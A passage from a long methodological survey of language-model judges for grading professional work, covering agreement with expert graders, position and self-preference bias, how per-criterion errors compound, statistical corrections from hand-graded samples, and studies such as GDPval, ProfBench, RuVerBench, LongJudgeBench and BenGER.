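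In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people graded 168 images, and their average weighted kappa with one another was 0.53. The model judge's kappa was between 0.53 and 0.58 with each person, and 0.73 with the majority verdict. The human figure should be compared with the 0.53 to 0.58 range, because a majority verdict of four people contains less random error than one person's grades. By that comparison, the judge was about as good as a fifth human grader, or slightly better. The alternative-annotator test is a formal procedure for assessing whether a judge could stand in for one of the graders.

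High human agreement can mislead in the opposite direction if the graders share a habit unrelated to quality. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 summaries of news articles that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated separately. The largest judge's ratings had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings but only 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers agreed with one another too closely to have been answering at random, as each one's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four. But their ratings varied mainly with the article being summarised and hardly at all with the system that had written the summary, so they were of little use for ranking systems.

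The supposed ceiling in that data set also depended heavily on procedure. The experts rated the summaries twice, and their alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71 in the second round, when they could see one another's first ratings. Some may have noticed real mistakes and others may have given way to their colleagues, but either way, a judge measured against the second round has a much higher level of agreement to match.

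At the other extreme, people may agree with each other so little that a judge's agreement with them means little. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.17 between human readers of research questions in astronomy. The judge agreed with the expert slightly more than another person did, yet the paper concludes that nobody can validate a judge against such labels and calls for fewer categories with clearer criteria. Two leading models from different companies had a kappa of 0.60 with each other. Their verdicts were therefore more repeatable than the humans', but this agreement doesn't show that the verdicts were correct, because two models may well make the same mistakes.

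### A consistent judge can be wrong

A benchmark maker without human grades can still run the judge several times and check whether its verdicts change. This measures reliability, and many judges score very well. Norman and colleagues repeated each MT-Bench judgement three to five times and measured each judge's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, was the most consistent, at 0.992.

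They then swapped the order of the two answers. This should not have affected the verdicts, since the content of each answer stayed the same, but Qwen changed its verdict on 19% of the pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was almost as consistent at 0.988, changed its verdict on 12%. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly consistent even though its verdicts would not depend on what either answer said.

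JudgeBench is a harder test, with pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. Qwen 3 8B was again very consistent, at 0.979, but its kappa against the correct labels was only 0.289, which means it kept repeating its mistakes. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth among the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, so good agreement with people's preferences doesn't guarantee that a judge can spot errors.

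A judge can be both consistent and accurate. Claude Opus 4.6 had a consistency of 0.974 and a kappa of 0.875 on JudgeBench, and swapping the order of the answers changed only 2% of its verdicts. All these tests used short answers, and the researchers switched off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning. The tests establish that reliability does not guarantee accuracy, but they don't show how often a current judge would misjudge a forty-page memo.

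Whether a rubric's criteria tend to rank deliverables in the same order can also be measured without human grades, but the result depends more on the set of deliverables than on the judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested this on 180 short science answers, each with a ten-item checklist. The answers were built so that the correct mark for every item was known. The standard coefficient was 0.522 for the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, and 0.523 for an error-free grader, although the judge was wrong on 4.7% of the items. In simulations with the same error rate, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality.

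### How errors on single criteria add up

A judge that is right on 95% of criteria can still fail most deliverables that meet every criterion in a long rubric. Suppose a rubric has 55 criteria, a deliverable meets all of them, and the judge's errors are independent. The probability that the judge passes the deliverable on every criterion is 0.95^55, or 6%. With 99% accuracy per criterion, it is 0.99^55, or 58%. The share of criteria marked as met would still average 95% or 99%, so a benchmark that reports the all-pass rate needs a much more accurate judge than one that reports the average share of criteria met.

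A less strict pass mark also reduces the effect of isolated mistakes by the judge. If a deliverable had to meet only 85% of the 55 criteria, flawless work would pass more than 99% of the time even with the 95% judge. But changing the pass mark changes what the score means. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday digital work, 54% of runs passed at a pass mark of 75%, 32% at the benchmark's own mark of 85%, and 7% at 95%. The ranking of the systems barely changed between pass marks of 75% and 90% but became less stable at 95%, where few runs passed. Much of the fall in pass rates may be real, since little work is nearly perfect, so the rates alone cannot show how much of it comes from the judge's errors.

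The chance that flawless work passes depends only on the judge's rate of false fails, and an overall accuracy figure does not separate false fails from false passes. Zhu's judge accepted 10.4% of the items that were absent from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. If those rates held for a rubric of 55 criteria, and errors were independent, the judge would pass flawless work about 95% of the time, but it would also pass about 10% of deliverables that miss exactly one criterion. Using its overall error rate of 4.7% as the rate of false fails would put the pass rate for flawless work at 7%.

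Errors are seldom independent, and correlation between them can help or hurt. Suppose the judge is right on 95% of criteria overall, but all its errors fall on the tenth of deliverables whose files it cannot open properly, where it wrongly fails half the criteria. Flawless work would then pass in full about 90% of the time, instead of the 6% expected if errors were independent. The pass rate is higher because the errors are concentrated in fewer deliverables, and a single error is enough to fail each one.

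If a pass requires meeting every criterion, a judge that misreads one criterion in every rubric and gets the other 54 right will never pass a flawless deliverable, even though its accuracy is 98%. At 95% accuracy, the pass rate for flawless work could be anywhere from 0% to 95%, depending on how the errors are distributed. Benchmark makers therefore have to look at that distribution as well as the average error rate.

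Zhu found such a pattern, with five of the 130 checklist items accounting for 25 of the judge's 85 errors. Rewriting those five items might remove almost a third of the errors and is more practical than looking for a better judge.

How a benchmark runs its judge may also affect the pattern. In *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark of professional workbooks, the judge receives all the criteria for a task in one session, and a workbook passes only if it earns full marks. If the judge misunderstands a sheet early on, that could affect several verdicts. Separate sessions would make this less likely, but would cost more and give the judge more chances to make independent mistakes.

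### Random error and bias

Some of a judge's errors are random, raising some deliverables' scores and lowering others' with no overall tendency. These errors average out as the number of tasks grows. Bias is the error that remains however many tasks are added.

Even without a judge, a score contains random error because the benchmark uses only a sample of possible tasks. *GDP.xlsx* puts the standard error from its choice of 70 tasks at no more than the square root of p(1 − p)/70 for a score of p, which is 6 percentage points at a score of 50%. Using four times as many tasks would halve that limit.

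Bias can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A's deliverables really meet 60% of the criteria and model B's meet 58%. The judge wrongly passes 5% of the unmet criteria for both models. But it wrongly fails 10% of the criteria that A meets and only 4% of those that B meets, perhaps because B lays out its work in a way that the judge finds easier to follow. The judge then reports

A: 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 56.0%

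B: 0.58 × 0.96 + 0.42 × 0.05 = 57.8%.

B now leads. Ten times as many tasks would cut the random error by about two thirds, but B's lead would still tend towards 1.8 points, so this wrong ranking would look more certain.

If the false-fail rate had been 10% for both models, A would still have led, 56.0% to 54.3%. A judge that wrongly fails every model's work at the same rate can still rank the models correctly, even though their scores are wrong. The comparison goes wrong when the judge's error rates depend on which model did the work.

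A judge can be more accurate on one model's answers than on another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges mark answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions with known solutions. Each judge's score was the share of correct answers it passed plus the share of wrong answers it failed, minus 1, so a perfect judge would score 1 and random guessing would score 0. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. In mathematics, the two models' true accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points, but the same judge's raw marks put the slightly weaker model ahead by 4.6 points.

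Adding judges reduces only the errors they do not share. If three judges are each wrong on 10% of criteria, independently, their majority vote is wrong on 2.8%. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority vote is still wrong on 10%.

A badly framed question can lead several judges to make the same mistake. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study of teams of AI agents in which a judge looked for statements that contradicted the facts, but also counted statements in which an agent reported a teammate's error. Three capable judges reproduced the fault when the researchers scored their labels the same way. The miscounting was more common in one of the conditions being compared, so it distorted the result rather than just adding noise.

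### Correcting a score with a small hand-graded sample

A benchmark maker who can't afford to have experts grade everything can have them grade a random sample that the judge also grades. The difference between the two scores on the sample is an estimate of the judge's bias, which the benchmark maker subtracts from the judge's overall score. Suppose the judge passes 62% of all deliverables. On the sample it passes 60%, while the experts pass 54%. The judge is 6 points too generous there, so the corrected estimate is

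62% − (60% − 54%) = 56%.

This method is called prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that it has no bias on average, whatever the sizes of the two sets, and derives its sampling error. In simplified notation, the variance is

p(1 − p) / n + (d − b²) / m,

where p is the share that the judge passes among n deliverables, m is the size of the separate hand-graded sample, d is the share of cases in which judge and expert disagree, and b is the judge's bias.

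Suppose the judge grades 1,000 deliverables and the experts grade a sample of 100. On the sample, the judge passes 10 that the experts fail and fails 4 that the experts pass, so d is 0.14 and b is 0.06. The standard error is 4.0 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 64%, which still includes the uncorrected 62%. With 400 hand-graded deliverables and the same rates, the interval would narrow to between 51% and 61%.

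The experts' grades alone would give 54% with a standard error of 5.0 points. The experts would have to grade about 155 deliverables instead of 100 to match the precision of the combined method, so in this example the judge saves roughly a third of their work. A less accurate judge would save less, and if its grades differed from the experts' on 30% of the sample, with the same bias, the combined method would be less precise than the experts' grades alone.

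A refinement of the method gives the judge less weight when it adds little information, but small samples remain a problem. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns that with very few hand grades, the basic correction can do worse than those grades alone. Its software requires at least 15 hand grades to run the calculation, but a precise score needs far more.

The correction also rests on several assumptions:

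- The sample must be random. If the experts grade only the short or easy deliverables, the measured bias may not apply to the rest.
- The judge, its instructions and the rubric must stay the same, because a new version may make different mistakes.
- The items must be independent, or the calculation must allow for their connection. A hundred criteria from two deliverables contain much less information than one criterion from each of a hundred.
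- The experts' grades must be the right target. If the experts are too impressed by attractive formatting, the corrected score will be too.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a different correction, which relaxes the first assumption. They estimate the rates of false passes and false fails from the sample and work backwards from the judge's score:

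true pass rate = (judge's pass rate − false-pass rate) / (1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate).

The sample may then contain a larger share of good work than the benchmark does, as long as the two error rates are the same in both. Measuring the error rates once and using them for every model would also require them to be the same across models.

In the reversed ranking, the formula corrects A's score from the judge's 56.0% to the true 60% when it uses A's own error rates. If the benchmark maker also uses A's rates for B, B's score rises from 57.8% to 62.1%, and its false lead widens from 1.8 points to 2.1. With B's own rates, the formula gives the true 58%. Fiedler found a case in real data in which sharing the error rates gave a confident result in the wrong direction, and he recommends checking the rates for each model first.

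Experts therefore need to grade some of each new model's work by hand. Comparisons in GDPval took more than an hour each, so a sample of 100 comparisons would take experts over 100 hours per model, compared with more than 1,980 hours for the full procedure.

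## Studies that compare judges with experts

The most direct test of a judge is to have it grade the same work as human experts. Researchers have tested judges this way on whether a deliverable meets a single criterion and on which of two whole deliverables is better. The best judges come close to careful human graders on single criteria but are less dependable on whole deliverables. Few of the studies use work that would take a professional hours.

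### GDPval's automated grader

OpenAI's GDPval study is the closest to long office work, since half of the benchmark's public tasks take a professional five hours or more. Patwardhan and colleagues built a grader on GPT-5, with high reasoning effort, to make the same comparisons as the experts. Over three runs, it agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time.

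The grader achieves about three quarters of the experts' agreement above chance. A coin flip would reach 50% agreement, so on a scale where chance scores 0% and perfect agreement scores 100%, the grader gets (65.7 − 50) / 50, or 31%, and the experts get 42%. The paper describes the gap between the grader and the experts as only 5%, before adjusting for chance.

Even this may overstate the grader's ability. A grader that always preferred the human's work would also reach 65.7% if the models' mean score were 0.34. The paper's win rates for four OpenAI models range from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5, so the true mean was probably not far from 0.34. The same doubt applies to the experts' 70.8%.

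The agreement figure leaves out 12 of the 220 public tasks that the grader often could not grade or was less likely to grade reliably. The grader had no internet access, so it could not assess tasks such as finding music online. It could run only Python, which ruled out three of the five tasks for software developers. It also struggled with sounds other than speech, and some documents rendered differently because it lacked their fonts. Grading those 12 tasks by coin flip would lower overall agreement only to about 64.8%. The omission matters more for the score of any single affected occupation.

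The grader also agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier findings of self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own model or model family. That is plausible for a grader built on GPT-5, but lower agreement alone does not show whether the grader was too generous or too harsh. Self-preference would mean that it overrated work by OpenAI's models more than equally good work by other companies' models.

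OpenAI calls the grader experimental and still recommends comparison by human experts.

*Joules-to-GDP* (October 2026), a smaller study, reports a similar result with a cheaper judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which compared work by GLM 5.2 on 220 tasks. Experts who did not know the judge's verdicts reviewed 32 randomly chosen comparisons and agreed with it on 23 (71.9%) about whether GLM had at least tied. With so few comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 84%, so the judge may be little better than a coin flip or better than GDPval's experts. The measure also merges wins and ties, so the percentage is not directly comparable with GDPval's. Three judges from different companies agreed with one another on 72% to 77% of the exact outcomes.

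### What the experts reward

The GDPval grader is meant to reproduce the experts' verdicts, and some evidence suggests that formatting strongly influences those verdicts. Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied most often in the first round and stood out for aesthetics, such as document formatting and slide layout. GPT-5 stood out for accuracy, including following instructions and calculating correctly. Formatting was the main reason experts gave for GPT-5's losses to the human. Claude led on every type of file except plain text, where GPT-5 led, although plain-text tasks also tend to come from different occupations.

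Patwardhan and colleagues then prompted GPT-5 to convert its files to images and check them for cut-off text, overlapping graphics and blank pages. Before this, over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. The prompt eliminated these and cut the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors from 86% to 64%. GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

Some of that gain may have come from better content, because the prompt also told GPT-5 to check that it had done everything the task asked. A client is also right to object to a PDF full of black squares. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether the experts gave presentation too much weight or the right amount. Grading content and presentation separately would help to answer this.

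### Single criteria in professional reports

*ProfBench*, from the chip company Nvidia, uses language models to judge reports of several pages. Its 80 tasks were written by 38 specialists in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, and are of the kind they might give a junior colleague. In one finance task, the model has to write an investment memo on how an international fund sold bonds to pay for vaccines, and on which other causes could be funded the same way. The tasks resemble long office work in subject and length, but they are text only, with no workbooks or slides.

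The specialist who wrote a task also wrote its 15 to 60 criteria and marked three models' responses against them. This produced 7,347 marks, each for one response on one criterion. Two other specialists in the same field re-marked 1,127 of these. Agreement was very high, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two graders) of 0.912.

*ProfBench* tested more than 40 models as judges on half of the data. Each judge received the response and one criterion, without the original task, and answered yes or no. The measure was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to both verdicts. For the verdict "met", the F1 score is

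One measure of agreement between the judge and the expert is 2 × (pairs that both mark as met) / (pairs the judge marks as met + pairs the expert marks as met).

The F1 score for "not met" works the same way, and macro-F1 is the average of the two.

The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a macro-F1 of 79.2%. The specialists agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.912, which would correspond to a macro-F1 of about 96% if their verdicts were split evenly between the two classes, so ambiguous criteria explain little of the judge's shortfall. Scores varied more by subject than among the leading models. GPT-5 at high effort reached 90.2% in physics but only 68.2% in chemistry and 69.4% in finance.

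The judge's instructions also affect how well it agrees with experts. *Rubricon* (2026) later ran four judges on over 3,400 of the *ProfBench* pairs, using both its own prompt and *ProfBench*'s, and its own generally produced better agreement with the specialists. GPT-5 mini did best, and its verdicts in eight repeated runs agreed with one another on 97.2% of criteria. In *ProfBench*'s tests, the same model's macro-F1 had been at most 77.7%, so much of its disagreement with experts is probably systematic and would not be removed by repeating the runs.

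These errors can cancel out in an average score. *ProfBench* weights each criterion by importance and reports the weighted share that a model meets. Its chosen judge scored all three models within 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points of the scores based on the specialists' marks, because many false passes and false fails offset each other. They would not offset each other in this way in an all-pass rate, which counts only responses that meet every criterion.

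### Long reports and records of coding work

RuVerBench, the test set introduced in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tests newer judges on longer material. It contains 2,458 instances, each pairing one criterion with one piece of work. The work is a research report in 1,615 instances, and these reports average 7,100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). In the other 843, it is the full record of an AI agent's work on a software project, including every tool it used and every failed attempt. These records average 49,400 tokens.

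Hired annotators and an internal group separately labelled every instance. They agreed on 90.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.808, and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. The graders were trained in the task, and those who graded the coding records had to understand Python and Linux. Unlike GDPval's graders, however, they were not experienced members of the relevant profession.

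The 18 judges are scored by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of met criteria that a judge passes and the share of unmet criteria that it fails. Random guessing gives 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7% on the reports and GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% on the coding records. The two human groups averaged 94.5% and 90.5% against the settled labels. That comparison slightly favours the humans, because any mistake that both groups made was treated as correct.

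Even a weak judge could do well on reports. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, scored 88.1% on them but 71.6% on the coding records. The records are harder because the evidence may be scattered over many steps. In one simplified example, a user asks an agent to reveal a secret key, and a hidden rule forbids the agent to reveal such keys or mention the rule. The agent refuses, citing the rule. The judge passes it for keeping the key secret, although the criterion was whether it kept the *rule* secret.

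Instructions that help one judge can harm another. On a fifth of the data, the researchers told six judges to pass work only if it met the criterion explicitly and completely. On the coding records, this instruction raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. On the reports, it changed no judge's score by more than 4 points.

Batching, or asking a judge about several criteria at once, made little difference to accuracy on RuVerBench's reports. On its coding records, every judge lost accuracy once it had four or five criteria to check, often by 10 points or more. Judges may lose accuracy in a similar way on large workbooks or folders of files, which RuVerBench did not test.

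Having the same judge mark an instance several times and taking the most common verdict helped modestly, and nearly all the improvement came within the first three to five votes. Combining different models might help more, because the three leading judges made mostly different mistakes. Their errors overlapped by an average of only 16% on reports and 21% on coding records.

RuVerBench's scores apply to a filtered set of criteria, which excludes those that were subjective, depended on missing information or combined several conditions. RuVerBench discarded about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or unverifiable, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date to check against. Real rubrics may contain more of these, and a judge still has to grade them.

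### Legal advice and the APEX benchmarks

Agreement has been lower in law. *LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 649 questions in Chinese, some from people seeking legal advice and others in the style of judicial examinations, with 12,337 criteria written by experts. To test the judge, Qwen3.6-27B, three legal experts marked six models' answers to 50 of the questions. On average, the judge and an expert gave the same verdict on 79.36% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.589.

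The answers are closer to a reply to a client's question than to a contract or a full legal memo. The experts received about $1.50 per question, and a question has 19 criteria on average, so grading six answers would take over 100 verdicts. The experts may therefore have hurried, which could explain some of the disagreement.

The judge did better at ranking models than at marking individual criteria. On average, the judge and each expert agreed on the order of 90% of the 15 possible pairs of the six models, which leaves one or two reversals. Two of the models differ by only 0.09 points on the full benchmark, so reversing them would hardly count as a mistake.

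APEX-v1-extended is more like office work. In *The AI Productivity Index* (2025), Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues describe its 400 tasks for investment bankers, consultants, lawyers and doctors, which take a professional 2.7 hours on average. They replaced the original version's panel of judges with Gemini 2.5 Pro alone and write that this "maintains high quality", but they do not report how well its grades agree with experts'. They also had each model do every task eight times, which does not test the judge.

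Some APEX criteria need little judgement. For example, one criterion in a published finance task requires a return of 29.79%, with any value from 29.49% to 30.09% counted as correct. *ProfBench*'s results for Gemini 2.5 Pro are some evidence of how it handles harder criteria, but they come from different tasks and a different prompt.

*APEX-Accounting* (2026), a more recent benchmark from the same series, did compare its judges with human graders. Its tasks involve spreadsheets, PDFs and bookkeeping files, and it tested ten candidate judges against the graders' majority verdict. The inexpensive DeepSeek V4 Flash reached an F1 score of 0.970, as high as Claude Opus 4.8. This is encouraging for realistic office work, but the score is not comparable with *ProfBench*'s macro-F1. If F1 covers only the verdict "met" and 90% of the criteria are met, a judge that marks every criterion as met scores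 0.947.

### Do judges favour their own family?

*ProfBench* directly measures how unequally a judge treats different models. For each of the three models whose work the specialists marked, it subtracts the share of criteria the specialists passed from the share the judge passed. A positive result means the judge was too generous. The bias index is the gap between the judge's highest and lowest results, so a judge that is equally strict with all three models has an index of zero.

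All three models also served as judges, so readers can look for self-preference. The table gives each judge's generosity in percentage points, with o3 at medium reasoning effort.

| Judge | Work by o3 | Work by DeepSeek R1 | Work by Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +3.0 | +0.8 | +1.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −11.6 | −9.3 | −8.8 |
| Grok 4 | +0.7 | +2.5 | +1.8 |

Only o3 graded its own work most generously, by about two points. DeepSeek R1 graded every model strictly, but Grok 4 least so. Grok 4 graded DeepSeek R1 most generously. The bias index can also be high for reasons other than self-preference. GPT-4.1 nano had one of the highest, 13.8 points, because it graded o3, a model from the same company, far too harshly.

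More reasoning usually brought a judge closer to the specialists but increased its bias. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the bias index rose from 0.6 points at low effort to 3.0 at high effort. The benchmark therefore used high effort only where it helped most, for physics, chemistry and questions of style, and low effort elsewhere. This lowered the index to 0.5 and matched Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall result, but cost $0.70 per run instead of $41.46. The combination was chosen after seeing the results on the same data, so it may do somewhat worse on new work.

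LexRubric's rankings also suggest that self-preference matters little when judges check narrow criteria. Three other judges ranked all 18 models, and each reversed only one or two of the 153 pairs in Qwen3.6-27B's ranking. One of them, GPT-5, reversed a single pair, so it moved GPT-5.2, another OpenAI model that was fourteenth in the main ranking, by at most one place. Some of this agreement was easy to reach, since four of the models scored below 18% and any judge would put them last.

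Self-preference could still be stronger when judges compare whole deliverables, because they have more freedom to reward a familiar style. GDPval's judge agreed less with experts on OpenAI models, which is a reason to suspect this.

### Judging whole documents

The largest test on whole documents is LongJudgeBench, which Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*. It combines six expert-graded data sets. The documents average about 9,250 tokens and include research reports, surveys of scientific literature, medical reviews and creative writing. Each report or review could take a person many hours to produce. In another data set, the only criterion is whether the final answer of a long chain of reasoning is correct, which has little to do with office work.

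The test covered eight model configurations, each with and without a rubric and with and without reference material. For most data sets, accuracy is the share of document pairs that the judge ranks in the same order as the experts. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with reference material, averaged 67.4%, and the mean over all 32 combinations was 56.4%.

Chen, Dong and colleagues call this accuracy only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges, because they got no credit for giving two documents equal scores unless the experts also tied them, or when a document was too long for them or they refused to grade it. On a set of 640 research reports, average accuracy was below chance, at 44.6%, yet every judge's scores had a weak positive rank correlation with the experts', between 0.18 and 0.38.

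Length alone did not explain the errors. In three of the data sets, four of the stronger judges were less accurate on longer documents. In another, they were most accurate on documents that were shorter than average but not the shortest. On creative writing, some judges were more accurate on longer pieces.

The content of a long document can mislead a judge more than its length. In one case, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecules is uncertain. The 12,000-token response mostly covered general points about the software, with a few sentences on the uncertain orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87. A rubric that only listed relevant topics could reward the same response.

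The judges' agreement with experts on structure varied widely. Experts ranked four literature surveys on each of 41 topics, once for structure and once for content. Given reference material, Qwen3-Max ordered 82% of the survey pairs as the experts did for structure, while GPT-5.2 matched them on 31%. Given a rubric instead, GPT-5.2 matched the experts on 72% of pairs for structure but 20% for content, where its ranking correlated negatively with theirs. Random mistakes would not produce such a reversal, so GPT-5.2 must have been rewarding something that the experts did not.

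LongJudgeBench provides less evidence on whether judges notice contradictions between sections. Chen, Dong and colleagues list consistency across sections among the special demands of long documents, but none of the six data sets has a separate grade for it. The closest grade is for logical structure, which also covers headings, organisation and the coherence of the reasoning. An analyst's report can be well organised and still give different revenue figures in its summary and appendix.

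The judges were often inconsistent. When the researchers swapped the order of two medical reviews, judges reversed their preference in 21% to 56% of cases, depending on the model. On creative writing the range was 11% to 79%. Averaging the two orders, as LongJudgeBench does, stops the first document from gaining an advantage, but does not make judges that choose by position any better at assessing quality.

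The experts' grades have limits as well. Two people graded each of the 640 research reports, and a third graded those on which they disagreed widely. The total cost was $2,260, or less than $1.80 per grading of a document of about 10,000 tokens. GDPval estimates that an expert's first look at a task costs $86. Even allowing for different wages, the research report graders probably read much less closely. They graded structure, presentation and bias, and did not have to check every fact.

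### From single criteria to whole deliverables

RuVerBench and LongJudgeBench have three judges in common, so the choice of model alone cannot explain the gap between the two kinds of question. The table shows these judges' results on research reports. In both LongJudgeBench columns, the judges had a rubric.

| Judge | Single criteria (RuVerBench) | Whole reports, plain text (LongJudgeBench) | Whole reports, original layout (LongJudgeBench) |
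|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 72.0% | 51.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 91.5% | 70.7% | 56.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.2% | 72.0% | 57.1% |

The reports, settings and measures differ, so the size of the gap means little. But a gap would appear even with the same reports and a perfect rubric. Suppose report A meets 16 of 20 criteria and report B meets 15, and the judge is right on 92% of criteria, with independent errors. The judge would put A ahead only 58% of the time, call a tie 21% of the time and put B ahead the other 21%. If B met only 10 criteria, the judge would put A ahead more than 99% of the time. High accuracy on single criteria is therefore enough to separate good work from poor work, but not to separate two deliverables of similar quality.

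A rubric can also leave out qualities that matter to experts. RuVerBench has no subjective criteria, but GDPval's experts often based their decisions on subjective grounds, including style, layout and relevance. A judge may mark every rubric item correctly even though no item covers whether the report answers the client's main question or makes the important finding easy to find.

Some requirements concern how the parts of a report relate to each other. One criterion might cover whether the summary gives the revenue forecast, and another whether the appendix calculates it. If both allow any figure in a certain range, a report with two different forecasts can pass. Catching the mismatch would require a separate criterion for consistency, and the judge would then need to compare distant passages, much as it does in the coding records where RuVerBench's judges were weakest.

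### What older studies say about newer models

Most of these studies tested models that companies have since replaced, and the evidence that newer judges agree better with experts is mixed. On ProfBench, GPT-5 at its best effort setting was no more accurate than the older o3. On LongJudgeBench, GPT-5.2 had a lower average score in every setting than Qwen3-32B, an older and much smaller model run with its thinking mode off. Very weak models do make poor judges, but greater general ability evidently doesn't always make a model a better judge.

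The work being judged has changed too. Agreement in GDPval was highest for the least capable models. As models improve, obvious failures become rarer, and the judge has to weigh smaller differences or find subtler mistakes. The 65.7% figure comes from 2025 models and could be too high for current deliverables, even with the same grader. A better judge might make up for this, but confirming that would require a new comparison with experts.

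RuVerBench also ranked the 18 judges separately on coding records from four different agents. The rankings were similar but not identical, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89, so the best judge for one agent's work may not be the best for another's.

Benchmark makers sometimes keep an old judge so that scores remain comparable, but the judge eventually grades models more capable than itself. This had already happened in 2025 in APEX-v1-extended, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 59.4% and graded GPT-5, which scored 67.0%. Checking a figure against a stated range is much easier than building the financial model that produces it, so a weaker model can still judge that criterion well. This advantage is smaller when the criterion depends on a point of law that the judge would have got wrong itself, particularly since Bencheck and colleagues give the judge only the response and the criterion.

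## Studies in which the experts disagree

When two experts give the same work very different marks, a language model judge cannot match both. Someone has to decide which mark counts as correct, or whether both do, before measuring the judge's accuracy.

Law has the best data on expert disagreement, because researchers have often had several lawyers mark the same piece of writing. Most of these data concern exam answers, which take at most two or three hours to write in the main studies, while GDPval's public tasks take a median of five hours. Exam candidates also get all the facts in advance and hand in a single text. In *SoK*, a survey of how people and models grade legal writing, Nagl (2026) does not claim that findings on exams carry over to memos, contracts or draft judgments.

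### How far law graders differ

In 1968, Stephen Klein and Frederick Hart had 17 US law professors grade the same essays without a scoring guide. As Nagl recounts, the reliability of one professor's grades was 0.58, on a scale where 1 means that the grades do not depend on who does the grading. The average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. A standard formula explains the difference. If one grader has reliability r, the average of k graders has

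k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

When a single expert's marks have a reliability (r) of 0.58, the average of two experts' marks has a reliability of 0.73, and the average of three has 0.81. An average of several experts' marks is therefore a much steadier reference for testing a judge than one expert's mark, as long as the experts' differences are random.

In *BenGER*, a benchmark of German legal reasoning, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) measured disagreement between expert reviewers on 45 answers to 15 exam cases. Each case had one answer by a person working without AI, one by a person who could use it, and one by a model. Three reviewers from a pool of five marked each answer independently, without knowing who or what had written it. They used a 100-point rubric with a pass mark of 50.

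The highest and lowest of the three marks were 23.9 points apart on average, or 5.2 grade points on the German scale of 0 to 18. A gap of that size could separate a fail at 48 points from a comfortable pass at 72.

Nagl and colleagues compare this with work by Clemens Hufeld (2024), who found an average gap of 6.47 grade points between the highest and lowest marks on a beginners' exam. But 15 or 16 people graded each of Hufeld's scripts, and the gap tends to grow with more graders. If the marks are roughly normally distributed, BenGER's gap of 5.2 among three graders implies a standard deviation of about 3.1 grade points, compared with 1.9 for Hufeld's. BenGER's reviewers therefore disagreed considerably more, although they had a rubric and Hufeld's graders had only a model solution. Harder cases may be part of the reason. The reviewers were also only at about the level of the first state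 examination, which German law students take at the end of their degree.

### A judge 0.01 points from the average

BenGER's main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, marked the same answers with the same rubric and a reference solution. On the 30 answers that people wrote, with or without AI, its marks averaged 0.01 points below the reviewers'.

That figure is not comparable with the 23.9 points between reviewers, because the judge's errors in opposite directions cancel out, while the gap between reviewers is always positive. A judge that gave all 30 answers the same mark, about 58, would also land close to the reviewers' average. The result was also partly luck, as the judge averaged 0.9, 0.7 and 3.5 points below the reviewers in three further runs.

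On individual answers, the judge's mark was on average 10.8 points above or below the reviewers' average. The 23.9-point gap between reviewers allows a rough estimate of how far a fourth reviewer would have been from the same average. If marks are normally distributed, the gap implies a standard deviation of about 14 points, which would put a fourth reviewer about 13 points away on average. Even a perfect judge would be 6.5 points away, because an average of three reviewers still contains random error. By this estimate, the judge was somewhat more accurate than a fourth reviewer would have been on the human-written answers. On the 15 model-written answers, its error was 13.1 points, about the same as a fourth reviewer's.

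### The alternative-annotator test

Nagl and colleagues also used the alternative-annotator test, which Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror devised in 2025 to decide whether a judge can stand in for a human grader. It needs no correct marks, only several people's marks for the same work, and it runs as follows:

1. Set one reviewer aside and take all the answers that this reviewer marked.
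2. For each answer, check whether the judge's mark or the reviewer's is closer to the marks of the remaining reviewers.
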